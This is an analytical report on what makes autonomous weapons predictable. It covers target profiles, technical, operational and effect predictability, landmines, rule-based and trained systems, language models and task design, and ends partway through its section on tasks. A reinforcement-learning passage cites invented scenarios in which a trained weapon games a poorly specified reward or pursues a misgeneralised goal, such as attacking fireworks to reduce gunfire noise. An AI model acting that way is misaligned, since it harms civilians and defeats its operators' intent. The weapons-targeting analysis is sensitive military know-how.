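# What determines how predictable an autonomous weapon is

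## What it means for an autonomous weapon to be predictable

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Armed forces already own many such weapons. Air defence systems can shoot down incoming rockets and aircraft on their own, and active protection systems defend tanks in much the same way. Some loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, stay in the air until they detect a radar's emissions, then fly at the radar and explode. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which fit the ICRC's definition.

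A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC observed in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules that a programmer had written in advance. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) distinguishes autonomy, which is the latitude a system has in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, which is the ability to work out the best course of action. It also says that autonomy comes in degrees, so by these definitions a crude device can be highly autonomous.

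Every autonomous weapon works from a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target. For an air defence system, the profile may be an object moving within a certain range of speeds along a certain trajectory. For an anti-radar weapon it is a radio-frequency signature, and for a landmine it is a weight. Objects that nobody had in mind may also produce readings that match the profile. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) therefore argue that a commander needs to know what falls inside the profile, including objects that no one means to hit.

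The profile is also why the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of an attack. The Dutch peace organisation PAX writes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that with other weapons, a human operator decides to attack a specific target and decides where and when. A missile may take an hour to arrive, but the user has already made those choices. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a profile, a point of release and perhaps limits on time and area. Whatever then comes within range of the sensors determines what the weapon attacks, when and where.

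Some uncertainty about the target is thus part of the definition, and better engineering cannot remove it. But the amount varies greatly. A crew that switches on its ship's defences for ten minutes in an empty sea has a much better idea of what they might hit than a crew that releases a loitering weapon over a city for a day. The difference matters to military commanders, who want to know what their own weapons will do, and under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. That law includes rules on distinction (attack only military targets), proportionality (do not cause excessive harm to civilians) and precaution (take care to avoid that harm). People have to apply those rules before the weapon strikes, so they must be able to foresee something about the strike.

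### Three things a user might want to foresee

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Someone must be able to answer it when the system is deployed, because an answer in hindsight is of no use to a commander. The question covers correct outcomes as well as errors, because a system can work exactly as designed and still produce a result that nobody wanted or foresaw.

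Predicting what an autonomous weapon will do can mean predicting how well it will perform its task, which actions it will take, or what effects those actions will have. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 study for UNIDIR, distinguishes between these three meanings.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance on a task in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. A recognition system that finds 90 of every 100 tanks in trials is technically predictable if it also finds about 90 of every 100 in the field. A poorer system that finds 60 in trials and 60 in the field is also technically predictable. A system that drops from 90 in trials to 60 in the field is not, even though it finds as many tanks in the field as the poorer system.

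Operational predictability is the extent to which someone can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone sent into a cave. Its operators know its purpose but can't predict its every movement, because its route depends on passages and obstacles they have never seen. This is true even if the drone is in perfect order and has flown well in every earlier cave, so a system can have high technical predictability but low operational predictability. This hardly matters if the drone only takes pictures, but if it carries a weapon, an unforeseen turn may determine whom it encounters.

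Predictability of effects is how well someone can anticipate the consequences of using the weapon. It depends on technical and operational predictability, and on facts about the surroundings that neither covers, such as who is standing next to the target.

The ICRC uses a simpler distinction between process and outcome. In the narrow sense, predictability is knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it is knowledge of the outcome that will result from activating the weapon in particular circumstances. The broad sense corresponds closely to predictability of effects. The narrow sense corresponds less closely to technical predictability, because a user may have good statistics on how often a trained recognition system succeeds without knowing the process inside it. Most importantly, under both schemes, knowledge of the machine is only part of what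 is needed to forecast its effects.

### Why a reliable weapon can still surprise its user

For a long time, engineers judged weapons by their reliability, meaning how seldom they fail. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to states discussing such weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Wallach (2016) argued that predictability needed a definition only because reliability was no longer a sufficient standard for increasingly autonomous machines. Testing and field experience can show how often a mechanical device breaks down, but they are a weaker guide to a device whose behaviour varies with what it senses.

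A weapon can be predictable without being reliable, or the reverse. If one in five shells in an old batch is a dud, the batch is unreliable, but a gunner who knows the rate can plan for it. A system that rarely fails may still fail in a way no one expected. Soldiers can prepare for an error only if they know it is possible, however rare or common it is. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If tests have shown that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. If an infrared sensor reads the heat of several clustered radiators as people, and no test ever produced that error, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

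When UNIDIR released his later study of data problems in autonomous systems, Holland Michel said that the failure modes of such systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is more convincing as a claim about the whole set of failures than about each one. A user can be sure that testing has missed some failures but cannot say which. Other failures are foreseeable, as when users know that the camera confuses trees with civilians.

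An autonomous weapon can also surprise its user without malfunctioning. If an anti-radar weapon finds and destroys an enemy radar, the attack would count as a success in a reliability score, even if the user learns only afterwards that a family lived next door.

### Whether prediction requires understanding

Predictability is distinct from understandability, which is how far a given person can grasp why a system does what it does. People often mention the two together, and Holland Michel treats them together, holding that a system should do what its users expect, and for intelligible reasons. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the anticipation of AI performance as a research field of its own, illustrates the difference with a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. An engineer may be able to explain the failure afterwards, but it was predictable only if someone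 could have anticipated it.

Sources disagree about how well a person must understand a system to predict what it will do. Minor and colleagues hold that a user who does not sufficiently understand a system cannot sufficiently predict it, but they do not ask for much technical knowledge. Moyes points out that the three speakers can hold their conversation over an online platform without knowing its inner workings. He wants the user of a weapon to have the same kind of functional understanding, enough to say beforehand which external conditions will trigger the use of force. Users of some trained systems cannot do even this. If developers have trained a system on examples of tanks and do not know which features it picks out, the user can say only that it will attack things that look like tanks "in some totally abstract and unexplainable way".

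*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues the opposite, that a forecaster does not need a model of the system's mechanism. A record of the conditions in which the system succeeded and failed may be enough to build a second model, which estimates the chance of success in the next case from the conditions alone. For example, such a model could predict that a self-driving car is less likely to arrive safely on a foggy mountain road without modelling the car's software.

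Both positions seem right within limits. A record of past performance supports forecasts about conditions that resemble those in the record. In other conditions, people need to know what triggers the system to have a basis for reasoning about what it will do. War produces such conditions fairly often, so Article 36's demand has more force for weapons than it would for most consumer software. Even so, understanding a system does not guarantee accurate forecasts, because someone who knows every rule in an air defence system may still not know what will fly past it.

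### Predictable to whom, and in how much detail

Predictability is better thought of as a relation between a weapon, a situation and someone who makes a forecast than as a property of the weapon alone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent, but go wrong in different places. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog. Two more depend on a mixture of winding roads and fog, and the last two show no pattern that a simple model could capture. A passenger who knows only the average cannot predict one car better than another. With a map, the passenger can predict fairly well how the car that struggles on winding roads will perform, but needs a weather report to do the same for the car that struggles in fog.

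How predictable a weapon is depends on who is predicting, so a claim that a weapon "is predictable" is incomplete unless it specifies that person. The weapon's developers have the test results but have never seen the valley where a unit will use it. The unit's commander knows the valley and may have read a two-page summary of the tests. Minor and colleagues describe prediction as combining both kinds of knowledge, of the technology and of the context. If the system learns, even expert knowledge of the general type may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to blame part 5* points out that one must also know what the particular machine has learned.

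Forecasts also differ in how detailed they are. The operators of the drone in the cave can predict that it will explore the cave, but not its fourth turn. The ICRC compares software that learns by trial and error to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. One can say that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not by what route or when. For many purposes only the destination matters, but a weapon's route matters too, because people may live along it. A vague enough forecast, such as "it will attack something that matches its profile", will come true of any weapon, so a forecast should be judged by whether it is detailed enough for the decision that someone has to make.

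Wallach defines a weapon as predictable when it behaves as anticipated, within the limits of the task, and achieves the intended result. This definition makes success part of predictability. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, just like one that always succeeds. The second usage is more helpful because it lets a person say that a weapon will foreseeably kill civilians. A user needs predictability to judge a weapon, and may well judge that no one should use it.

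### A forecast as a chain of chances

In Wallach's view nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. There are only degrees of predictability, which one can in theory express as a probability. For an autonomous weapon it helps to break that probability into parts. The formulation that follows is this report's own:

P(effect) = Σ P(situation) × P(behaviour | situation) × P(effect | situation, behaviour)

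For each situation the weapon might meet and each way it might behave there, the formula multiplies the chance of the situation by the chance of that behaviour in it and by the chance of the effect given both. It then adds up the results. The vertical bar means "given".

In a simplified example with invented figures, a user releases an anti-radar weapon over an area and wants to know the chance that it will harm a civilian. There are three possible situations, and the weapon harms no one unless it attacks.

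| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of an attack | Chance of civilian harm if it attacks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military radar, nobody near it | 70% | 95% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Military radar beside occupied houses | 10% | 95% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Only a civilian transmitter with a similar signal | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% |

The total chance of harm to civilians is about 6.6 per cent, and most of it comes from the row with the houses. If engineers perfected the weapon so that it attacked every military radar and nothing else, the total would rise slightly, to 6.7 per cent, because the weapon would never miss the radar beside the houses. If instead the engineers changed nothing and the user found out that nobody lives near any radar in the area, the row with the houses would drop out and the total would fall to about 1 per cent.

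Holland Michel's three kinds of predictability involve different terms of the chain. Technical predictability concerns the middle term, that is, whether the system still behaves in a given situation as it did in testing. Operational predictability involves the first two terms, because anticipating the system's actions on a mission requires some idea of what it will meet there. Predictability of effects involves all three.

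A user can go wrong with such a sum in several ways. The figures may be false, for instance because the testers worked in better weather. Even correct figures can leave a single outcome uncertain. Someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time will still often miscall a single toss. The worst problem is a missing row. Nobody drawing up the table for the infrared sensor would have included a row for clustered radiators, and care with the other rows would not have made up for that. How far anyone can measure such figures for a real weapon is discussed later.

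As Wallach notes, risk is usually measured as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. The same small chance of unexpected behaviour is therefore far more serious in a system that can launch a ballistic missile than in one that fires a machine gun.

### The landmine as a test case

The anti-personnel landmine is a good test of these definitions because it is so simple. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since the presence or contact of a person or vehicle sets them off without anyone deciding at that moment to detonate them. The ICRC uses the mine to show how its terms differ. A mine can be highly reliable if it always detonates under a certain weight. It is highly predictable in the narrow sense because that rule is easy to learn. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense because the person who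 lays it does not know who or what will step on it, or when.

A landmine's response to a footstep is nearly certain, since a heavy enough footstep sets it off and a lighter one does not. The effect of the explosion is also fairly clear, given what explosives do to people at that distance. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the situation, such as who will step on the mine, and work on the fuse will not reduce it. The mine is also about as easy to understand as a weapon can be, which shows that someone can fully understand a weapon's mechanism and still be unable to predict its victims.

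How predictable the effects of mines are depends on how detailed the prediction has to be. Anyone who lays thousands of mines where people farm and walk to school can foresee that civilians will be among the casualties, but can't usefully predict who will trigger any single mine or when. According to the ICRC, not knowing who would trigger a mine and when led to indiscriminate effects in most places where armies used these weapons, and to the 1997 treaty that prohibits them.

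Like a mine, the anti-radar loitering weapon is reliable and follows a simple rule, but its user does not know which radar it will attack, where, when, or who will be nearby. It is still more predictable than a mine in practice, because only certain transmitters produce the signal it is set to detect, whereas almost anyone can set off a mine. The narrower the class of things that fit a weapon's target profile, the more the user knows about what it will hit, even without knowing which member of the class it will be.

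### The six factors

If predictability depended on the mechanism alone, one could certify a weapon once and be done with it. The landmine shows that this will not work, and so the question becomes which features of a weapon and its use make a forecast easier or harder. The list that organises the rest of this report comes from Holland Michel. UNIDIR published his study in September 2020, and in UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the announcement that went with it, he described his aim as clearing up the ambiguities around predictability by bringing the science to the policy debate. The ICRC had named many of the same influences a year earlier, among them technical design, the task, the environment, the time and area of operation, and the interaction of many systems in a swarm. The six factors are:

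- The type of system, above all whether it follows fixed rules or a model that developers have trained on data. Trained models are open to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use.
- The task, meaning what the weapon has to find, decide and do.
- The complexity of the environment in which it operates.
- Learning during use, or self-learning: a change in a system's behaviour that the system makes from its own experience after it has entered service.
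- The scale and length of the deployment. With many copies in use, a shared fault, one defect present in every copy, can make them fail together.
- The number of friendly and adversary systems that the weapon meets. Groups of systems can show emergent behaviour, which is conduct that no one has written into any single one of them.

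## The type of system: fixed rules, trained models and general-purpose AI

The first factor on Holland Michel's list is the type of system, meaning the way a weapon turns sensor readings into actions. It determines the middle term in the chain of chances, which is the chance of a given behaviour in a given situation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that policymakers and machine-learning researchers both distinguish poorly between conventional autonomous weapons and those that run on modern AI, and that existing treaties do not distinguish between them at all. Anyone forecasting a weapon's behaviour needs this distinction, because what they can know before launch depends on the type.

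| Type | Example | What sets the response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Landmine | A physical threshold |
| Written rules | Ship defence gun, anti-radar loitering munition | Conditions that a programmer wrote |
| Trained recogniser | Camera guidance that picks out tanks | A model fitted to labelled images |
| Trained control policy | Software that flies a fighter in a dogfight | A model fitted by trial and error to a score |
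| General-purpose language model | A model that drafts plans or issues orders | A model fitted to a vast body of text, plus the instructions it receives |

One weapon can combine several types of system. A drone may use a trained model to recognise targets, with written rules that limit what it can do, for example by blocking any attack outside a set area. The user can then be fairly sure of the limits but unsure what the model will do within them.

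### Fixed triggers and written rules

A fixed trigger responds to one quantity, such as weight. Its maker can state in one sentence how it responds to every possible input, and check this on a test bench. Written rules can cover several quantities at once, and armed forces have relied on them for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, lists four systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot: the Phalanx ship defence gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence missiles and loitering munitions of the Harpy class.

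Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper are radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that guns of this kind judge whether an object is a threat mainly from its speed and heading, usually without AI. Suppose that such a gun fires at anything that approaches faster than 300 metres per second on a course that will pass within 500 metres of the ship (these figures are invented). An engineer could plot the whole rule on a graph of speed against passing distance and shade the region in which the gun fires. Every object that the radar can report falls somewhere on that graph, so a crew can use it to consider in advance which friendly aircraft or decoys the gun might fire at.

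The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars, also follows written rules. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how it works. The user designates an area, and the weapon flies there and circles for up to nine hours (its maker's figure) while its sensor searches for radar signals in preset frequency bands. If it detects a match, it can home in on the source without supervision. If the radar shuts down, the weapon can break off and resume circling. An enemy crew that switches off its radar may therefore just divert the attack to another radar hours later.

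An ordinary homing missile can follow rules as simple as the Harpy's, but it has very little time and space to search. Because the Harpy flies for a long time, the same rule may apply in many more situations. Bode and Watts conclude that loitering munitions can make it harder to foresee when, where and against whom an army will use force.

A human operator can reduce some of this uncertainty. The Harop, a later weapon from the same maker, carries a camera and a two-way data link. Its operator chooses the area and can redirect the weapon in flight. The operator also inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can call the attack off, for example if a civilian walks into view. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers advertise most of them as needing a person's approval for each strike, but could not confirm from public sources that armies use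 them that way. It is also unclear whether anyone has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

### Why a trained recogniser is harder to predict

A system cannot tell a tank from a bus by speed and heading, and nobody has managed to write a rule that does so from the brightness of individual pixels. Developers therefore show a model many correctly labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, which produces a very long formula that nobody wrote by hand.

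Unlike the ship's gun, a trained system cannot be fully described on a sheet of paper. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Testers can try a few million of them, and no specification covers the rest. The contract may use the word "tank", but no document defines which patterns of pixels count as one. Wood adds that training cannot include every scenario from every angle, in every environment and in all weather, so a trained system almost always keeps some capacity to surprise people.

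Before launch, the user has test scores instead of a rule. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common procedure, in which developers randomly split one collection of data, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The score is a fair estimate of accuracy on new images from the same source. It is a much less reliable estimate for images from elsewhere, and accuracy often falls in unfamiliar conditions, as the section on the environment explains.

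A recogniser can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. Many recognisers give each label a raw score z and turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

P(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all the labels on the model's list, so the percentages always add up to 100. Suppose a model's only labels are tank, truck and bus, and its camera picks up a combine harvester. If the harvester's shape produces scores of 6, 2 and 1 for those labels, the model classifies it as a tank with almost 98 per cent confidence. A rule that permits attacks only above 95 per cent would permit an attack on it. Developers can add a label for "none of these", but then they need examples of everything else the camera might pick up. They can also adjust the percentages so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time, but this also requires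 data that resemble the battlefield.

Some engineers hope that explanations of a model's answers will help. One common tool produces a heat map showing which parts of an image counted most towards an answer. Wood recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a model analysed a picture of a dog. The heat map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked nearly the same as the one for a transverse flute. A soldier who saw only the husky map might well have trusted it. Wood concludes that explanations mostly help the engineers who design and repair a system, while soldiers need to learn when it works and when it fails. He compares this to working with animals in combat, whose handlers can predict what they will do without fully understanding why.

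Wood also assumes that states acting in good faith will set their systems cautiously, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer false ones. If so, users can expect most errors to be missed targets, even though they can't foresee each error. But this caution works best on doubtful cases, and the system did not treat the harvester as doubtful.

### AI guidance in weapons already in use

In 2023 Bode and Watts cited a claim that no weapon in active service combined lethal force with machine learning, because the safety of such software was hard to certify. They found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons in their own catalogue, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, has since described a growing number of weapons with onboard computer vision and other AI functions, including drones, loitering munitions, air defences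 and ground vehicles.

The Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it is to establish what such software does in battle. In 2021 news outlets around the world reported that one had hunted down people in Libya without a human command. The story came from a UN panel of experts, which, according to CEPA, could offer no evidence that the drone had operated autonomously. The maker, STM, had advertised the Kargu-2's machine-learning algorithms as a means of striking fixed and moving targets. It later said that the software identifies and tracks targets but a human operator must engage them, and an engineer who had worked on the drone privately told CEPA the same. Both the advertising and the denial come from people with a stake in the product, and there is no independent public proof either way.

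In Ukraine, much of the interest has been in terminal guidance. A pilot marks a target on the drone's video feed, and software then tracks it and steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. As long as the software stays on the object the pilot marked, a person has chosen the target and the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The user has to predict only whether the software will keep tracking that object. If the software loses the object and is free to pick another that looks similar, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, and the user also faces all the uncertainty about trained recognisers.

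Manufacturers say they could make weapons more autonomous. Bode and Watts quote officials at AeroVironment, the US company that makes the Switchblade loitering munition, who said in early 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Such statements describe what a machine can do but don't include error rates. Battlefield video is not much better as evidence, because a viewer who sees a drone hit a vehicle usually can't tell whether a person or a program steered it.

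### Control policies trained by reinforcement learning

A recogniser labels what the sensors see. Other software decides how to move, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from feedback on its own actions. At each moment the program receives a description of the situation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the program's policy, its way of choosing an action for each situation, so as to make the expected total as large as possible:

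E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, E means the average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The engineers write the rewards, usually for a simulator, and the system learns the manoeuvres itself over millions of trials.

Before launch, the user can know what the engineers rewarded and how often the policy succeeded in simulation, but its moves are much harder to foresee. Bode and Watts quote Holland Michel's warning that learning-based systems may reach their goals in ways that people would not find logical or reasonable. Errors can also build on one another. If a policy turns a drone the wrong way, everything the drone's sensors detect afterwards is different, whereas a recogniser that mislabels one photograph does not change the next.

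The reward may be a poor measure of what the engineers wanted. Colijn and Podar imagine a system tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire that therefore attacks building sites and fireworks. They also describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that did well in training pursues a different objective in new situations. This can happen whenever two objectives lead to the same behaviour in the simulator. If every simulated enemy came from the east, a policy that attacks enemies and a policy that attacks anything coming from the east would earn identical scores, and no further test in that simulator would distinguish them. Colijn and Podar's scenarios are invented, so they are not evidence of how often such failures occur. Their paper also overgeneralises in describing autonomous weapons as black boxes, since most of those now in service follow written rules.

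In the AlphaDogfight Trials, part of the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, trained programs reliably outperformed human pilots in several areas of close-range air combat. Wood thinks it almost certain that people cannot fully trace the reasons for some of these programs' decisions, but this doesn't worry him much because there is little scope for mistaken targets when one fighter jet faces another. He seems right about that setting. Nobody can predict which way the aircraft will turn, so its operational predictability is low, but its effects are fairly predictable as long as nothing except the opponent is within reach. The effects would be less predictable if the same program flew over a city.

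### Why determinism does not guarantee predictability

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Written rules are usually deterministic, and a trained recogniser is essentially deterministic once its developers have stopped training it. Being deterministic does not necessarily make these systems predictable.

Toole and Page tested this idea in *Predicting Cellular Automata* (2011) on elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest deterministic systems. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

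Toole and Page ran all 256 rules on rings of 20 cells. For each rule, they tested how well a simple predictor could use the starting values of a cell and its two neighbours to predict that cell's value 53 steps later. The predictor was based on 1,000 runs, which showed how often each of the eight starting patterns led to a 0 or a 1. It always chose the more frequent result, and Toole and Page scored it on 500 new runs. Blind guessing would be right about half the time.

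| Class of rule | Typical behaviour | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I | Settles into one uniform state | 99.8% |
| II | Settles into fixed or repeating patterns | 75.9% |
| III | Looks random | 54.5% |
| IV | Mixes order and randomness | 55.4% |

Each of these rules is deterministic and fits on one line, yet the predictor did little better than chance on most of the rules in the last two classes. In the second class, its accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Under rule 232, each cell adopts the majority value among itself and its neighbours, and a predictor with unlimited training would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Rule 170 is about as simple as a rule can be, since each cell just copies one neighbour, but the predictor was right 50 per cent of the time. The copied values travel around the ring, so after 53 steps the cell holds a value that began 13 places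 away, outside the predictor's input.

Someone who knew the rule and all 20 starting values could calculate every result exactly, so the uncertainty came only from the predictor's narrow view and simple method. A weapon's user is often in a similar position, knowing the rule but little about the conditions in which it will operate. Adding predictors does not necessarily help. For rule 232, Toole and Page calculated that a vote among three neighbouring predictors would be right 91 per cent of the time, less often than the best of them alone, partly because their errors were not independent.

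Rule 2 also shows that a high accuracy score can be misleading. Its cells are 0 seven-eighths of the time, so a predictor that always outputs 0 is right in 87.5 per cent of cases but never predicts a 1, which would be the only outcome that mattered if it represented an attack on a civilian vehicle.

Wood thinks that, since people can't know what even a fully determinate program will encounter, they should ask what any system will do in a given situation. This question separates the types of system well, because an engineer can often answer it for written rules by reading them, while for a trained model someone generally has to produce the input and run the model. Wood adds that commanders can't foresee every action of human soldiers either. That comparison has limits, since commanders share training, a language and common sense with their soldiers and so can guess how they will handle something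 new.

### General-purpose language models

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, then train it further to follow instructions. It is general-purpose because no one built it for a single task. In a military system it might summarise reports, draft a plan or pass orders to drones. Unlike a recogniser, which can only return a label from its list, a language model can propose an action that nobody listed. Engineers can restrict it by accepting only outputs from a fixed menu, but they must still predict which item the model will pick.

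A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. It scores every possible next word (strictly, fragments of words), divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula. The software then usually draws the next word at random according to those probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely word. If the most likely word had a 95 per cent chance at each of 100 steps, the software would draw it every time in only about 0.6 per cent of answers. Most of the other answers would mean the same thing in different words, but a single word can change the meaning of an order, and each word drawn affects the ones that follow.

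Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the software always choose the most likely word. Some variation may remain because computers round off their sums, so a result can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, which can in turn depend on what else the computer is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks. Even if the same prompt always produced the same plan, this would be of limited use in war, because the reports that make up a prompt are never quite the same twice and a different wording of the same facts may lead to a different plan.

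In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, publicly disputed whether such models are fit for autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might still prove critical to national defence, and called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital. He also said that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

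DW (2026) reported that officials threatened to invoke Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply. Earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written on X that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic repeated its argument about reliability and said it would challenge any designation in court.

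Parnell's post described what the department intended to do, which doesn't show whether the models are reliable enough. Anthropic's judgement carries some weight because the company has seen its own models' failures directly and was arguing against a use that a customer wanted to pay for. But it was also a party to the dispute, and it published no test results with either statement, so outsiders cannot tell how unreliable the models were, or at which tasks. Both statements concern the models of February 2026.

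### Whether simpler means more predictable

Across these types, from the landmine to the language model, it becomes steadily harder to say what a system will do in a given situation. But a simpler weapon is not necessarily more predictable in use.

Air defences that follow written rules have surprised their crews. According to the US Defense Department's account of the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship Missouri came under missile attack and released chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 (discussed in a later section). Bode and Watts, who studied air defences, observe that automation can give operators less to do but make their job more complex, because they must understand what the system will do and where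 its limits lie.

A system that follows written rules also becomes hard to predict when it has many of them. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways, and no one will test them all. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a think-tank study of accidents, assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon performs its basic functions under most conditions. But it says this may depend on the environment, the set of targets and the length of time involved, none of which is a property of the software.

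A simple weapon may also be unable to make the distinction its user cares about. Suppose five military trucks and five buses will drive down a road in an unknown order. One weapon follows a fixed rule and attacks the first hot engine it detects. Another uses a trained recogniser that responds to 90 per cent of trucks and 5 per cent of buses. The first weapon's response to any vehicle is certain, but a user who predicts that it will hit a truck has only a 50 per cent chance of being right. With the second weapon, each attack has about a 95 per cent chance of being on a truck, although no one can say exactly how the recogniser reached its answer.

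That advantage holds only if the recogniser's test error rates also apply on that road. The user of the simple weapon can work out the odds from the traffic alone, but the user of the trained one also needs to know whether the tests covered similar vehicles, lighting and viewing angles, and may have no way to find out before the attack.

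## The task: what the weapon is asked to find, decide and do

A weapon can be easy to predict on one task and hard to predict on another, even with the same software. According to the ICRC, predictability depends partly on how complex the task is and on the options open to the system, because those options limit what it can do. Much also depends on how well sensors can detect whatever makes something a target, and on how much freedom the system has to choose its means. It also matters whether anyone can state exactly what would count as success.

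A thermostat's task is about as favourable to predictability as any. It measures temperature directly, it can only switch the heating on or off, and it succeeds if the room stays between two set temperatures. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares the thermostat with an automatic train shuttle, robots that play chess and football, and a self-driving car. The chess robot has far more options than the thermostat, but a camera can capture the whole board and the rules never change. The car has to interpret data from several kinds of sensor while driving among a changing number of other vehicles, under traffic rules that are hard to formalise.

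### One aircraft, four tasks

Imagine a small drone with a warhead, satellite navigation, a radio receiver, a camera and enough fuel for two hours. Its user can give it any of four tasks.

| Task | What the user knows at launch | What the machine determines |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to a coordinate and explode | The target, the place and the approximate time | Steering |
| Home on a radar emission | The search area, the time limit and the type of signal | Which transmitter it attacks, where and when |
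| Search an area for armoured vehicles | The search area, the time limit and the recogniser's test scores | Where it looks, what it treats as an armoured vehicle, which one it attacks and when |
| Find fighters among civilians | The search area and the time limit | Where it looks, whom it treats as a fighter, whom it attacks and when |

The first task does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, since autonomy in navigation alone is not enough, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says explicitly. Success on this task is a distance, which testers can measure. Suppose that half of all test flights end within 5 metres of the aim point, and that the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction. The chance of landing within r metres is then:

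P(within r) = 1 − 0.5^((r/5)²)

This gives about 94 per cent for 10 metres and 99.8 per cent for 15. The user still can't be sure who will be there when the drone arrives.

When the drone homes on a radar, its receiver measures the radar's transmissions, which are also what make the radar useful to the enemy. Success is still easy to define, since the drone either hits the source of the signal or misses it. As with the Harpy, the remaining uncertainty is which radar the drone will attack and who will be near it.

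The camera records only light, so a trained recogniser has to infer whether an object is an armoured vehicle. Success is also harder to define, because the user probably doesn't want the drone to waste its warhead on a burnt-out tank, and certainly doesn't want it to attack one that friendly troops captured yesterday. The forecast also depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the area. If there are 10 armoured vehicles and 200 others, and the recogniser accepts 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles and 1 per cent of the others, it will accept about nine armoured vehicles and two others if the drone sees them all. Roughly 82 per cent of its matches are then correct.

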